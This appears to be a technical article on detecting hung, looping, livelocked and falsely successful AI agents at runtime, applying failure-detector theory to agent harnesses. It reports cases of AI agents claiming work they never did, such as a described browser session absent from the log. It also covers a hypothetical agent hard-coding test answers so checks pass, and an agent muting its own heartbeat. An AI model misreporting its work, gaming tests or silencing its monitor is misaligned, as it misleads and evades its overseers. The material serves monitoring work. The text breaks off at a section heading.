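# Detecting stuck, looping and silently failing AI agents at runtime

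## How AI agents run, and how they fail without crashing

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action, carrying it out with a tool and reading the result. Agents now write software, search the web and handle customer requests, some of them for hours or days at a time. Ordinary software usually stops and prints an error when it fails, but an agent can fail and keep running. It may wait forever on a command, keep retrying the same failing edit, work on the wrong problem, or report success on a task it has not done. Runtime failure detection means catching these failures while the agent is still running, or at the latest when it submits its result.

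### The agent loop

An agent consists of a model, which produces text, and a harness, which is an ordinary program that calls the model, runs its tools and keeps the history of the work so far.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for the company's agent toolkit, describes a coding agent handling a request to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. The harness sends the model the request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns a tool call to run the tests. The harness runs them, adds the output (three failures) to the history and calls the model again. The model returns calls to read the source file and the test file. With their contents in the history, it returns calls to make an edit and rerun the tests, and all three pass. The model then returns a plain-text reply that it has fixed the bug, and the loop ends because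 the reply contains no tool call.

A step is one round of model call, action and result, and a run is the whole sequence of steps. Vendors use other terms, and they don't always define them the same way. Anthropic's documentation calls a single round a "turn". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), which describes OpenAI's coding agent, uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the agent's reply, which can include hundreds of tool calls.

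The loop doesn't check whether the task is done. It ends when the model stops calling tools, and Bolin notes that the final message may even be a question to the user. Anthropic's toolkit labels a run that ends this way "success", whether or not the tests pass.

A monitor is a process that watches a run and can raise an alarm. If it sits in the harness, which every call passes through, it can log the start and end times of each model call and tool call, the arguments and result of every tool call, the model's text, and the running cost. It can also inspect the files or database rows that the agent was supposed to change. It has less access to the model's reasoning. In Bolin's walk-through, the server returns the reasoning as a short summary plus an encrypted block that the harness can only pass back. Only someone who runs the model on their own hardware can read its internal activations,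 which are the numbers inside the network as it computes.

### One task, five ways to fail

The simplest health check for a program tests whether its process is still running. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) points out that Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, relies on liveness probes that return yes or no. That works well enough for ordinary services, which report their own status accurately, but an agent may not do so. The test-fixing agent can fail in five ways that such a probe handles badly. Most of the cases below come from *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studied 255 bug reports from four open-source agent projects. In each report, the failure depended on how the harness handled a particular model response.

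The simple check was designed to catch crashes. Usually, an exception ends the session, the process exits and the log records an error. In one report on Google's Gemini CLI, however, the server rejected a history in which the number of tool results did not match the number of tool calls, and then rejected every later prompt for the same reason. The program kept running, but Chen and colleagues still count this as a crash because the user could not continue the session.

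In a hang, the agent takes no further steps. For example, the test command might start a helper process and then exceed its time limit. The harness kills the command, but the helper keeps running and holds the output channel open, so the harness waits for an end-of-output signal that never arrives. This happened in OpenAI's Codex. An outside observer sees a "working" status, a live process and no new history entries, and would see the same for a while during a slow but healthy test run.

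An agent in a loop repeats the same or equivalent steps to no effect. Another Gemini CLI report describes an agent that tried to replace text that did not exist in the file. The tool returned zero occurrences, and the agent re-read the file and tried again with the same flaw, continuing until it hit the iteration limit or the user closed the session. Because the process keeps running and producing new steps while the bill grows, an observer can detect the problem only by comparing the steps with each other.

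*DeLoop* (2026) offers a strict criterion for that comparison: a step is a repeat if the agent has already made the same tool call with the same arguments and received the same result. In its example, an agent counting clusters of servers on a grid ran one search three times without marking the server it had found, so it got the same coordinates each time. The condition on results matters because a coding agent that reruns its tests after every edit makes identical calls, and those that return new output are not wasted. The criterion misses an agent that rewords its failing edit each time, and Chen and colleagues single out such near-repeats as the hard case.

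Livelock is continued activity without progress, and it can occur without repeated steps. Suppose the tests fail because of a wrong setting in the test environment, but the agent has decided that auth.ts mishandles expired logins. It rewrites a function, gets a new error, fixes that, adds a helper, and fixes the import. Each step is new and seems sensible, but the number of passing tests doesn't change. A liveness probe and a search for repeated steps would both miss this because neither tracks that number.

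*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs of terminal-based coding agents using models from 2025. Human annotators, working from a model's draft labels, marked the step after which each run never recovered. In 24% of the runs, the agent spent most of its remaining steps trying to repair a misdiagnosed fault. The median run of this kind continued for 21 more steps, and together these runs accounted for 39% of all steps wasted after the marked point, more than any other pattern. Another 15% of the runs mostly repeated the same failed approach.

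False success is when the agent says the task is done but it is not. The test-fixing agent might write that all three tests pass without having run them. A Codex user reported a very similar case, in which the agent described starting the development server, opening the browser's developer tools, clearing the network log and observing the request. The user had never granted access to those tools, and the harness had no record of any such calls. The process check can't catch this failure because the run ends normally. Detecting it requires comparing the agent's closing message with the tool log.

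False success is one kind of silent failure, in which a run misses its goal without any error or crash. A run can also fail silently without the agent claiming success. In another Codex case, the harness shortened a long history into a summary that left out the edits already made, and the agent drew up a new plan and waited for the user as if it had just started. Outright errors can also go unseen. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant system in which the model turned errors into plausible text for the user, even though the system had 4,286 unit tests.

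Estimates of how common these failures are vary by source. Of the 255 bug reports, 108 concerned silent errors, 71 crashes, 34 raw error messages shown to the user, 33 loops and 9 hangs. These counts probably understate silent errors, because nobody reports a failure they did not notice, and hangs, because the study excluded network and streaming faults, which are an obvious cause of them. In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) classified 1,100 failed coding runs on small open-weight models and attributed 35.1% to no-progress loops or exhausted budgets. For one model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, that share ranged from 3% to 95% depending on the harness, so a rate measured in one setup is a poor guide to the rate in another. Production figures are lower because they are shares of all runs, not just failed ones. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) found loops in about 5% of coding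 runs at Meta. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that false success accounted for 3% to 76% of failures, depending on the test environment.

### Detectors and how to score them

Most of the vocabulary comes from engineers who were detecting dead and stuck programs long before language models existed. A failure detector is a component that reports which processes appear to have failed, though it can be wrong. A heartbeat is a regular signal that a process sends to show it is alive. A watchdog is a timer or process that acts, typically by forcing a restart, unless the watched system resets it in time. A supervisor is a process that starts other processes and restarts them by fixed rules when they fail.

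Embedded devices that nobody is around to reboot have long relied on watchdog timers. Much of the present design of supervisors comes from Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson developed for telephone switches. Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg developed the theory of failure detectors in 1996, judging them by completeness (eventually suspecting every real failure) and accuracy (not suspecting healthy processes).

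For the test-fixing agent, each tool catches only some failures. A watchdog that resets at every new step will catch the hang, but a looping agent keeps resetting it, so it never fires. A heartbeat from the harness can miss a loop, a livelock and some hangs because it can continue through them. A supervisor restarts the agent after a crash but treats false success as a normal exit.

Comparing monitors takes numbers. Suppose, as an invented example, that a monitor watches 1,000 runs, of which 100 fail:

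| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Healthy runs | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of failed runs that the monitor flags, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy runs that it flags, 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged runs that failed, 60 out of 105, or about 57%. Precision depends on how often runs fail. If only 20 of the 1,000 runs failed, the same monitor would flag 12 of them along with 49 healthy runs, and precision would drop to about 20%.

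Many monitors produce a score and leave the operator to choose the threshold for an alarm. AUROC rates the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random failed run scores above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if two failed runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy runs score 0.5 and 0.1, the failed run scores higher in three of the four possible failed-healthy pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

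Zhao, Li and colleagues had a separate model read the first part of a run and judge whether the run was already past recovery. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but its recall was only 28.8%, even when it was given the task's requirements. Reporting precision alone would have hidden how many unrecoverable runs it missed.

### Why a step limit is not enough

The most common safeguard is much cruder. It stops the run after a fixed number of steps or a fixed amount of money. Anthropic offers both limits in its toolkit but sets neither by default, and it recommends a budget for agents in production. Some limit is worth having. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 faults, across 47 of them, where a repeating path had no firm limit. In one case, a planner kept calling the model until the reply parsed correctly, discarding every parsing error.

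But a step limit acts late. In the runs that Zhao, Li and colleagues annotated, the error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7, while the median failed run lasted 27 steps. In one of their cases, an agent's command to enter a code repository failed at step 2 without printing anything, and the agent built an entire website in the wrong directory. The first error message appeared at step 23. A step limit high enough for healthy runs would not have prevented this. A step limit also can't catch a hung agent, because a hung agent takes no steps, so stopping one requires a time limit.

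Tightening the limit cuts off good work. A limit of two turns in Anthropic's auth.ts example would have stopped the agent just before its edit. In the hardest setting of *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026), a 24-turn limit ended seven of the ten runs in which the agent had its full history, although all ten had used no more than twice the reference number of tool calls. The limit is hard to set because, as Steinder and Franke point out, nobody knows in advance how long an agent's loop will be.

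Step count is a poor signal of failure. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analyzed 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents, all on the same 500 tasks. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%, but hard tasks produce both long runs and failures. Across different agents on the same task, the pattern reversed. Successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6, and the successful runs were longer on 63% of the tasks where some agents succeeded and others failed. That comparison is also confounded, since stronger agents may work more thoroughly. A tight step limit is most likely to stop agents on difficult tasks they might have solved.

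A step limit does not catch false success, because the agent stops by itself. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents whose stored experience of a tool had gone out of date. In one condition, 347 of 348 failed runs ended with a reply reporting the task as done, according to a simple keyword test. Runs that reached the step limit had no final reply and were counted as not reporting success, so the limit stopped at most one of the 348.

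## What a failure detector can and cannot guarantee

Suppose the test-fixing agent started its test command ten minutes ago and has logged nothing since. The operator wants a monitor that raises an alarm if the agent has died and stays quiet if the tests are just slow. No monitor can guarantee both without some assumption about how long things take. Researchers in distributed computing proved this for programs much simpler than agents, and also worked out which weaker guarantees are possible.

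### A slow process looks like a dead one

The theory deals with processes that run on different machines and learn about each other only through messages. A process crashes if it stops early and never resumes, and a process that does not crash is "correct". The system is asynchronous if there is no limit on how long a message takes to arrive or how long a process takes to perform its next step. In 1985, Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson showed that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee that the processes in an asynchronous system agree on a value if even one of them may crash. In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), Chandra and Toueg attributed this impossibility to the difficulty of telling a crashed process from a very slow one.

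*On the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors in Partially Synchronous Systems* (Larrea, Fernández and Arévalo) gives a short proof, using only two processes, that a monitor that catches every crash can also raise an alarm about a healthy agent. In one run, the agent crashes at the start, and the monitor must suspect it at some point, say at minute 15. In another run, the agent is healthy, but everything it sends arrives after minute 16. By minute 15 the monitor has received nothing in either run, so it behaves the same way in both and raises a false alarm in the second. Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem, because for any waiting time there is a healthy run with a longer delay.

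The argument needs no infinite delays. It goes through even if delays have an upper limit, as long as nobody knows what the limit is. A known limit changes the picture completely. Freiling, Guerraoui and Kuznetsov, in *The Failure Detector Abstraction*, calculate how long a process must wait for a reply before it can conclude that the other side has crashed:

ρ = Δ + s·δ + δ·Δ

The time limit is counted in steps of the waiting process. Its request takes at most Δ of these steps to arrive. The other process needs s of its own steps to read the request and answer, which can take up to s·δ steps of the waiting process, since the waiting process may run up to δ times as fast. The reply takes at most Δ steps of the slower process to arrive, or up to δ·Δ steps of the waiting process. With Δ = 100, s = 5 and δ = 3, the total is 100 + 15 + 300 = 415 steps, and a process that stays silent for longer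 has certainly crashed.

Ordinary networks have no such limits. Freiling and colleagues cite years of measurements showing that Internet round-trip times have a long tail, so a generous time-out makes a mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out. An operator can impose limits on an agent, though. If the harness kills every command after ten minutes and abandons every model request after five, a step with one command can't last much more than 15 minutes, and a longer silence means something has broken. The 15-minute limit is only as reliable as its enforcement. In the Codex hang described earlier, the harness killed the command on time but still got stuck.

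### Degrees of completeness and accuracy

Since a detector that never errs is usually out of reach, Chandra and Toueg grade detectors by the mistakes they make. In their model each process has its own detector module, which keeps a list of the processes it currently suspects. It can add a name at any time and take it off again later. Completeness is about the processes that crash, and it comes in two grades:

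- Strong completeness: every correct process eventually suspects every crashed process, and never stops suspecting it.
- Weak completeness: for every crashed process, at least one correct process eventually does so.

Accuracy limits the false suspicions, and it comes in four grades:

- Strong accuracy: nobody suspects a process before it crashes.
- Weak accuracy: there is at least one correct process that nobody ever suspects.
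- Eventual strong accuracy: after some point in time, no correct process suspects another correct process.
- Eventual weak accuracy: after some point in time, there is at least one correct process that no correct process suspects.

Two grades times four give eight classes of detector. The diamond in the symbols stands for "eventually".

| | Strong accuracy | Weak accuracy | Eventual strong accuracy | Eventual weak accuracy |
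|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong completeness | Perfect (P) | Strong (S) | Eventually perfect (◇P) | Eventually strong (◇S) |
| Weak completeness | Quasi-perfect (Q) | Weak (W) | Eventually quasi-perfect (◇Q) | Eventually weak (◇W) |

Completeness alone is worthless. A detector that permanently suspects every process is strongly complete, because it suspects all the crashed ones, but it gives no information about which processes have crashed. Larrea and colleagues add that a detector that never suspects any process is strongly accurate. On the previous section's scores, suspecting every process gives a recall and a false-alarm rate of 100%, and suspecting none gives 0% for both.

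The difference between the two rows of the table is minor, because processes can turn weak completeness into strong completeness by gossip. Each process regularly sends its list of suspects to all the others. A process that receives a list adds the names to its own and removes the sender, which must be alive to have sent it. Every process therefore learns of a crash that any one of them has noticed, and the others stop suspecting a healthy process when they receive its next message. The columns matter more, because Larrea and colleagues prove that when the limit on delays is unknown, or takes effect only after some unknown time, nobody can build a detector from the first two columns, even if at most one process ever crashes. Under those conditions, a detector can guarantee only eventual accuracy.

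### Why a detector that keeps making mistakes is still useful

The weakest of the eight classes, ◇W, allows detector modules to keep adding healthy processes to their lists of suspects and removing them forever. It also allows every module to wrongly suspect some healthy processes for the whole run. Chandra and Toueg show that ◇W is still enough for the processes to reach agreement, as long as a majority of them stay up.

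Their algorithm proceeds in rounds, each with a different coordinator, which proposes a value. The other processes wait until the proposal arrives or their detector suspects the coordinator, in which case they reject the round and move on. A value becomes final only after a majority has accepted it. Any two majorities share at least one member, and the accepted value reaches every later coordinator through that member, so two different values can never both become final. A false suspicion wastes a round, and a detector that kept making mistakes forever could prevent any decision, but neither could make the processes decide on different values.

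The value of an unreliable detector depends on what the system does with its alarms. In this algorithm a suspicion is only a hint, and a wrongly suspected process carries on as a full member. Chandra and Toueg contrast this with Isis, a toolkit for distributed programs, which expelled any suspected process and in effect forced it to crash. The Isis detector looked perfect to the rest of the system because every process it suspected was soon removed. But a premature time-out removed a live process, so time-outs had to be close to the worst-case delay. A system that tolerates false suspicions can set them near the average delay. An agent's operator has much the same choice. Killing the agent at every alarm removes any doubt about whether it is still running, but can lose hours of work if the agent was only slow. If an alarm only leads to a closer look, it can come much earlier.

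Most real detectors use time-outs, and Chandra and Toueg describe one that adjusts them after mistakes. Every process regularly sends a heartbeat. If none arrives within the time-out, the receiver suspects the sender. If a message arrives later, the receiver withdraws the suspicion and lengthens the time-out for that sender. Suppose healthy messages are never more than 200 seconds apart, the time-out starts at 60 seconds, and each mistake adds 30. The detector can then make at most five mistakes, at 60, 90, 120, 150 and 180 seconds. Once the time-out reaches 210 seconds, the detector makes no more mistakes, but it can take up to 210 seconds to notice a real crash. Aspnes (2020), in *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems*, describes a detector that needs no chosen increment because it suspects any process that has not answered within twice the longest round trip so far.

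Both rules work only if delays have some upper limit, even an unknown one. An agent's delays may not have one, because the agent chooses its own commands. After a week of three-minute test runs, it may start a six-hour data conversion, and a time-out tuned on the test runs will be too short again.

### One monitor and one agent

Many of these distinctions exist because many processes watch each other. With AI agents, usually one monitor watches one agent, and several of the distinctions disappear. Aspnes points out that the grades of completeness differ in how many processes do the suspecting, and the grades of accuracy in how many escape suspicion. With a single monitor, "every watcher" and "at least one watcher" mean the same thing, so strong and weak completeness merge. With a single agent, "no healthy agent is suspected" and "at least one healthy agent is not suspected" also mean the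 same thing, as long as the monitor doesn't count as the unsuspected process. Strong accuracy still differs slightly because it also forbids suspecting an agent before it crashes.

That leaves two classes to distinguish, perfect and eventually perfect. Freiling and colleagues define a perfect detector for one monitor and one agent as one where the monitor never suspects the agent unless it has crashed, and eventually suspects it permanently if it has. By the two-run argument, a perfect detector requires known limits on delay.

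Eventual perfection is easier to achieve than it sounds, and it guarantees less. A monitor that raises false alarms for the first two hours and none afterwards is eventually perfect, but its alarms are unreliable throughout a 90-minute run. Chandra and Toueg remark that in practice a detector only has to work correctly for long enough for the algorithm to finish its task. That period also has to start early enough in the run. This is a reason to carry an agent monitor's learned time-outs over from one run to the next, so that the mistakes fall in the early runs.

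The guarantees also hold only while the monitoring process is running. In the many-process model, the remaining processes keep monitoring when one crashes, but a single monitor has no backup. If it runs inside the harness, it may stop when the harness does. In the Codex hang, the harness itself was stuck, so any check that had to wait for the same code would have been stuck too.

The difference between weak and strong guarantees matters again when an operator adds monitors or agents. If three monitors watch one agent, weak completeness means that at least one of them notices a crash, which helps only if its alarm reaches someone who can act. In a fleet of 50 agents, weak accuracy would mean that at least one agent never triggers a false alarm. That is enough for processes to reach agreement, but it is little help to an operator who has to deal with false alarms about the other 49.

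### Whether a running agent will ever finish

A monitor checking for a crash looks for something that has already happened, but an operator watching a busy agent wants to predict whether it will finish.

No general procedure can determine from an agent's program and task whether its run will end. This follows from the halting problem, which goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. Suppose a program H could take any program and its input and always report correctly whether that program stops. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D runs forever if H reports that the program stops, and otherwise D stops. Given its own text, D would stop exactly if it did not stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. The same limit applies to an agent that can run arbitrary code, because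 its task might be to run a given program and reply when the program exits. A procedure that could predict whether every agent run ends could therefore predict whether every program stops.

This result rules out only a single method that works for every case. Many individual cases are easy. For example, a loop that counts to ten will stop, while a loop without an exit will not. The result also doesn't prevent a harness from cutting every run off after 200 steps, which guarantees that the run ends as long as each step does. And it assumes unlimited memory. A machine with n bits of memory has only 2ⁿ possible states, so if it is deterministic and still running after 2ⁿ steps, it must have repeated a state and will never stop. In principle, one could find out whether it stops by letting it run that long, but this is impractical because even one kilobyte of memory allows 2⁸¹⁹² states, a number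 with more than 2,400 digits.

Watching the run does not get around the difficulty. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave the distinction between safety and liveness properties its standard form in 1985. If a run violates a safety property, some finite part of the run shows the violation, and nothing that happens later can repair it. "The agent never deletes a file outside its own directory" is a safety property, because a single log entry can disprove it. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite stretch of a run. "The agent eventually finishes" is a liveness property. After 10,000 fruitless steps, the next step might be the last one needed, so no log of any length can disprove the claim.

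"The agent finishes within 200 steps" is a safety property, because an agent that starts step 201 has violated it. Every practical monitor for stuck agents substitutes a checkable rule like this for the question of whether the agent is stuck. Another such rule requires the number of passing tests to rise at least once every 30 steps. An alarm proves only that the agent broke the rule. Whether the agent is really stuck remains a guess, and the quality of that guess depends on how well somebody chose the 200 or the 30.

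Freiling and colleagues note that accuracy is a safety property and completeness is a liveness property. A test can therefore reveal a false alarm, but no finite test can show that a detector is incomplete, because a detector that has not flagged a dead agent for an hour might still flag it a minute later. Testing for missed failures requires a deadline, such as an alarm within five minutes of the crash.

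### When a repeated state proves an endless loop

For some programs, a repeated state proves that the program will loop forever. Let sₜ be the complete state of the program after t steps, and suppose that the next state depends only on the current one, so that sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ) for some fixed function f. If s₃ = s₇, then s₄ = s₈, s₅ = s₉ and so on, and the program cycles through the same four states forever. This is also why the finite machine above must loop once a state recurs.

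The proof depends on strict conditions: the state must be complete, the program deterministic and the system closed, meaning that nothing outside it affects the next step. Harvard's course notes *Failure detectors* explain that a deterministic server's behavior can depend only on the messages it has received, not on a clock or any source of randomness.

An agent built on a language model normally meets none of the three conditions. Its history grows with every step, so its complete state can't recur unless the harness shortens the history. A monitor that finds "the same state" has left the history out of its comparison, but the history can affect what the agent does next. For example, a third identical error message may lead the model to try something different. The model also samples its output, so even an identical history can lead to a different action. If it has a fixed 2% chance of breaking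 out of a loop at each repeat, it will eventually break out with probability 1. Estimating that chance is part of loop detection.

An agent that repeats a call and gets the same result may not be stuck, because something outside it can change the next result. Suppose an agent checks a build server once a minute, gets "still running" eleven times, and finds the build finished on the twelfth check. Checks two to eleven all count as repeats under the *DeLoop* criterion of same call, same arguments and same result, although the agent did nothing wrong. A run of identical failures can end in the same way when another program releases a lock or a rate limit expires.

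The argument does hold for the parts of a harness that are ordinary code. In the Gemini CLI session that Chen and colleagues counted as a crash, each later prompt included the same faulty history and went through the same fixed check. Unless the history or the check changes, every further prompt must fail, and a monitor that recognizes the error can report this as a certainty. The argument does not hold for the planner in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, which called the model again whenever its reply failed to parse, because each reply was a new sample that might have parsed.

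### Failures that are not clean crashes

Chandra and Toueg assume that a process follows its program until it falls silent, but agents often go wrong while still producing output. Researchers in distributed computing call any departure from the assigned program, malicious or not, a Byzantine fault. Detecting every such fault is hopeless, so they have looked for parts of the problem that they can solve.

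One such part is muteness, which Doudou, Garbinato and colleagues (1999) define as the failure of a process that stops sending the messages its algorithm requires but may go on sending others, such as "I am alive". A detector that relies on heartbeats will miss it. *Tolerating Arbitrary Failures With State Machine Replication* (Doudou, Garbinato and Guerraoui, 2005) defines muteness relative to a particular algorithm A. A process is mute to an observer if, from some time on, the observer receives no more A messages from it. A crashed process is always mute, but a mute process may still be running. The Codex hang fits this description. An ordinary time-out can catch it if the monitor counts completed steps and ignores the "working" display.

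The drawback is that the detector depends on the algorithm. Any algorithm can use Chandra and Toueg's detector as a black box, but the one that Doudou and colleagues built in 2005 needs two inputs from the algorithm: a notice whenever a process has sent a proper message, and at the start of each round a list of the processes from which a message is now due. It also adjusts its time-out every round, for instance by doubling it. This works for algorithms with regular rounds, in which every healthy process must send all the others a message at least once every set number of rounds. They note that without a restriction of this kind, nobody could build the detector even if all delays had known limits, because a healthy process might have nothing to send.

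Agents have no regular rounds, so the operator has to impose an obligation, such as requiring every command to return within ten minutes. Even then, the proof may fail because Doudou and colleagues assume that the gaps between messages don't grow along with the time-out. If they did, the time-out might never catch up. An agent whose instructions allow hour-long commands may well start some, so raising the time-out could also lengthen the gaps.

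An agent that keeps sending messages in the right form is not mute, even if their content is wrong. An agent stuck in a loop is therefore never mute while it keeps issuing well-formed tool calls.

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, in *The Fault Detection Problem* (2009), go further and ask which arbitrary faults anyone can detect from messages at all. In their model every node (a process on the network) has an assigned deterministic algorithm and signs its messages, so that no other node can forge them. The only evidence is evidence that some node sent or received a message. What a node does on its own local terminal leaves no trace for the others. They sort all faults into four classes:

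- A commission fault occurs when a node sends messages that a correct node would never send.
- An omission fault occurs when a node does not send a message that it should have sent.
- An ambiguous fault lets the correct nodes conclude that something is wrong, but not that it lies with the particular nodes under suspicion.
- A non-observable fault leaves everything that the correct nodes see consistent with a run in which nobody was faulty.

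Only commission and omission faults can be detected. The proof that the other two classes cannot be detected resembles the slow-or-dead argument. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov construct two runs that look identical to the correct nodes, although the suspects are at fault in only one of them. A detector would have to accuse the suspects in one run and clear them in the other from the same information.

Their example shows how hard it can be to identify a faulty node. Two nodes each send a number between 1 and 10 to a third node, which adds them and passes the sum to a fourth. If the fourth node receives 23, at least one of the other three is faulty, because the sum can't exceed 20. But it can't tell which one, or whether there are several. If it receives 17, it has no reason to suspect a fault, even if the true sum is 12.

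Of the two detectable classes of fault, omissions are harder to detect. A commission fault leaves signed messages that anyone can check later, but an omission fault leaves no such proof, because the missing message may still arrive and clear the suspect. Detecting omissions also takes more traffic. If up to f nodes may be faulty, the worst case for each original message is f + 2 messages with commission faults and 3f + 4 with omission faults, or three and seven messages when f = 1. Known limits on communication and processing time remove the uncertainty about omissions, as they do for crashes.

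These definitions are hard to apply to agents because they compare a node with the algorithm it should have followed, and nobody can write down the algorithm a correct language model would follow. Since the model samples its text, it could produce almost any message. Operators can instead write rules about the work, such as requiring the tests to run after the last edit. If such rules replace the algorithm, the four classes apply fairly well to agents.

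The Codex agent described a browser session it never had, and the log proves the description false. Every tool call goes through the harness, so the absence of a browser call from the log is conclusive, unlike a missing network message. A detector can establish that an agent skipped a required test run only once the agent submits its result, because until then it may still run the tests.

Such rules cannot identify some other failures. If three tests fail after an edit, the fault may lie in the edit, the test environment or the tool that reported the result, much as with the sum of 23. Or suppose the agent has changed auth.ts to recognize the test inputs and return the expected answers. The tests pass, and the agent truthfully reports that they passed. A monitor that checks only which commands ran and how they ended cannot distinguish this from a genuine fix. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov note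 that the limits they describe change when other kinds of evidence are available. Here, a reviewer could read the edit or run tests that the agent has not seen.

Applied to the five kinds of failure, these results come out as follows.

| Failure | What a monitor can prove | What it can only suspect | Assumption behind the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | The process has exited, or a fixed check will reject every further request | That a silent agent on another machine is dead | The operating system reports the exit; for a fixed check, neither the check nor the rejected data changes; for a remote agent, only a known limit on delays turns suspicion into proof |
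| Hang | No step has finished within the stated time | That no step ever will | The monitor runs separately from the harness and has a working clock; proof of a permanent hang also needs a known limit on every model call and command |
| Loop | The agent has made the same call with the same arguments and got the same result | That it will keep doing so | The log is complete; proof of an endless loop also needs a complete state that recurs in a deterministic, closed system |
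| Livelock | A chosen measure, such as the number of passing tests, has not improved for a set number of steps | That the agent is getting nowhere and will not recover | The measurement is correct; the suspicion is only as good as the link between the measure and the task |
| False success | The agent's report contradicts the log, or the result fails a required check | That the work is wrong although every check passes | Every tool call goes through the log, and the check states a real requirement of the task |

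## Detecting an agent that has gone silent

A monitor has little evidence of a hang except how long the agent has been silent. Silence proves a hang only if every model call and command has a known time limit, so the operator has to decide which signal the monitor should wait for and how long it should wait before raising an alarm.

### Which signal to wait for

The easiest heartbeat to add, a background thread that sends "I am alive" every ten seconds, is almost useless for detecting hangs. The thread runs independently of the agent's main loop, so it keeps sending heartbeats even when the loop is blocked on a command that never returns. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin et al., 2026) proposes a common format for agents to report their state to a server. It recommends sending the heartbeat from the main work loop, along with a counter that goes up only when the agent completes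 some work, such as a model call or a tool call.

The progress counter matters more than which thread sends the heartbeat. Many simple harnesses block while a command runs, so a heartbeat from the main loop would stop during every healthy ten-minute test run. A background thread can safely send the heartbeat if it only reads the counter and only the main loop advances it. The monitor then measures progress by when the counter last changed.

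An agent can produce heartbeats at four levels:

| Signal | Where it comes from | What its absence suggests | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process heartbeat | A timer in the harness | The harness, its machine or the network has failed | A blocked main loop |
| Model-call activity | Pieces of the model's reply as they arrive | The model provider or the connection has stalled | A hang in a tool or in the harness |
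| Tool-call activity | Output, processor use or file changes from the running command | The command is stuck, or is working quietly | A hang in the model call or in the harness |
| Completed step | The harness, once it has added the result to the history | Something in the current step is stuck | Which part is stuck |

Only step completion covers the whole agent. In the Codex hang, the process was alive, no model call was open and the command was no longer running, so only a timer on completed steps would have caught the problem. The other signals help locate a fault and often allow shorter time-outs, because a one-minute pause partway through a reply is more suspicious than a step that has taken a minute.

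Some agent systems use "heartbeat" for a message sent to the agent rather than by it. In *CORAL* (2026), where several agents search for better solutions to a problem, a heartbeat is a prompt from a manager program that, for example, makes an agent reflect after each attempt. The agents can change how often these prompts come. That control is reasonable for reminders, but an agent should have none over the signal that shows whether it is alive. In one case, an agent muted itself by writing to a heartbeat file.

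### Measuring speed and mistakes

Eventual guarantees say nothing about how soon a detector notices a crash or how often it is wrong. Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, introduced three measures for this:

- Detection time runs from the crash until the detector suspects the process for good.
- Mistake recurrence time runs from the start of one false suspicion to the start of the next.
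- Mistake duration is the time the detector takes to withdraw a false suspicion.

Both measures of mistakes are necessary. Suppose one detector alternates between trusting a healthy agent for 12 minutes and suspecting it for 4, while another alternates between 3 minutes and 1 minute. Both are right 75% of the time, but the second raises four times as many false alarms. The second is much worse if every alarm kills the agent, but the two are equally good for a scheduler that only checks occasionally whether the agent is available.

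The usual time-out method restarts a timer whenever a heartbeat arrives, and Chen, Toueg and Aguilera point out two flaws in it. First, if one heartbeat travels unusually fast, the timer for the next one starts early, and a normal heartbeat can then miss the deadline. Second, the last heartbeat before a crash may be very slow, which delays the start of the final timer. The worst-case detection time is therefore the time-out plus the longest possible message delay.

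Their alternative ties each deadline to the sending schedule. The process sends heartbeat i at a fixed time σᵢ, and the monitor sets a deadline τᵢ = σᵢ + δ. From τᵢ until the next deadline, the monitor treats the process as alive only if it has received heartbeat i or a later one. If the process sends a heartbeat every η seconds, the detection time is at most δ + η, because a process that crashes just after sending one heartbeat will miss the deadline for the next.

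They also show how to choose η and δ. Suppose an operator wants to detect a crash within 30 seconds, and wants false alarms to occur at most once a month and last at most a minute, on average. If the network loses 1% of messages and delays the rest by an average of 0.02 seconds, with exponentially distributed delays, their procedure gives η = 9.97 and δ = 20.03 seconds. By each deadline, the process has sent three heartbeats that would count, the last about a tenth of a second earlier. A false alarm requires all three to be lost or late, which happens at only a few deadlines in a million.

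This version needs synchronized clocks. Without them, the monitor can use recent heartbeats to estimate when the next one should arrive, then add a constant safety margin. *Definition and Specification of Accrual Failure Detectors* (Défago, Urbán and colleagues, 2005) describes this rule. With an estimate of 12:00:10 and a five-second margin, the monitor suspects the agent if no heartbeat has arrived by 12:00:15.

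The rule suits process heartbeats, which follow a schedule, but completed steps come at irregular intervals. An agent's next step may be a quick file read or a ten-minute test run, so the average duration of past steps doesn't predict how long the next one will take.

### How much call times vary

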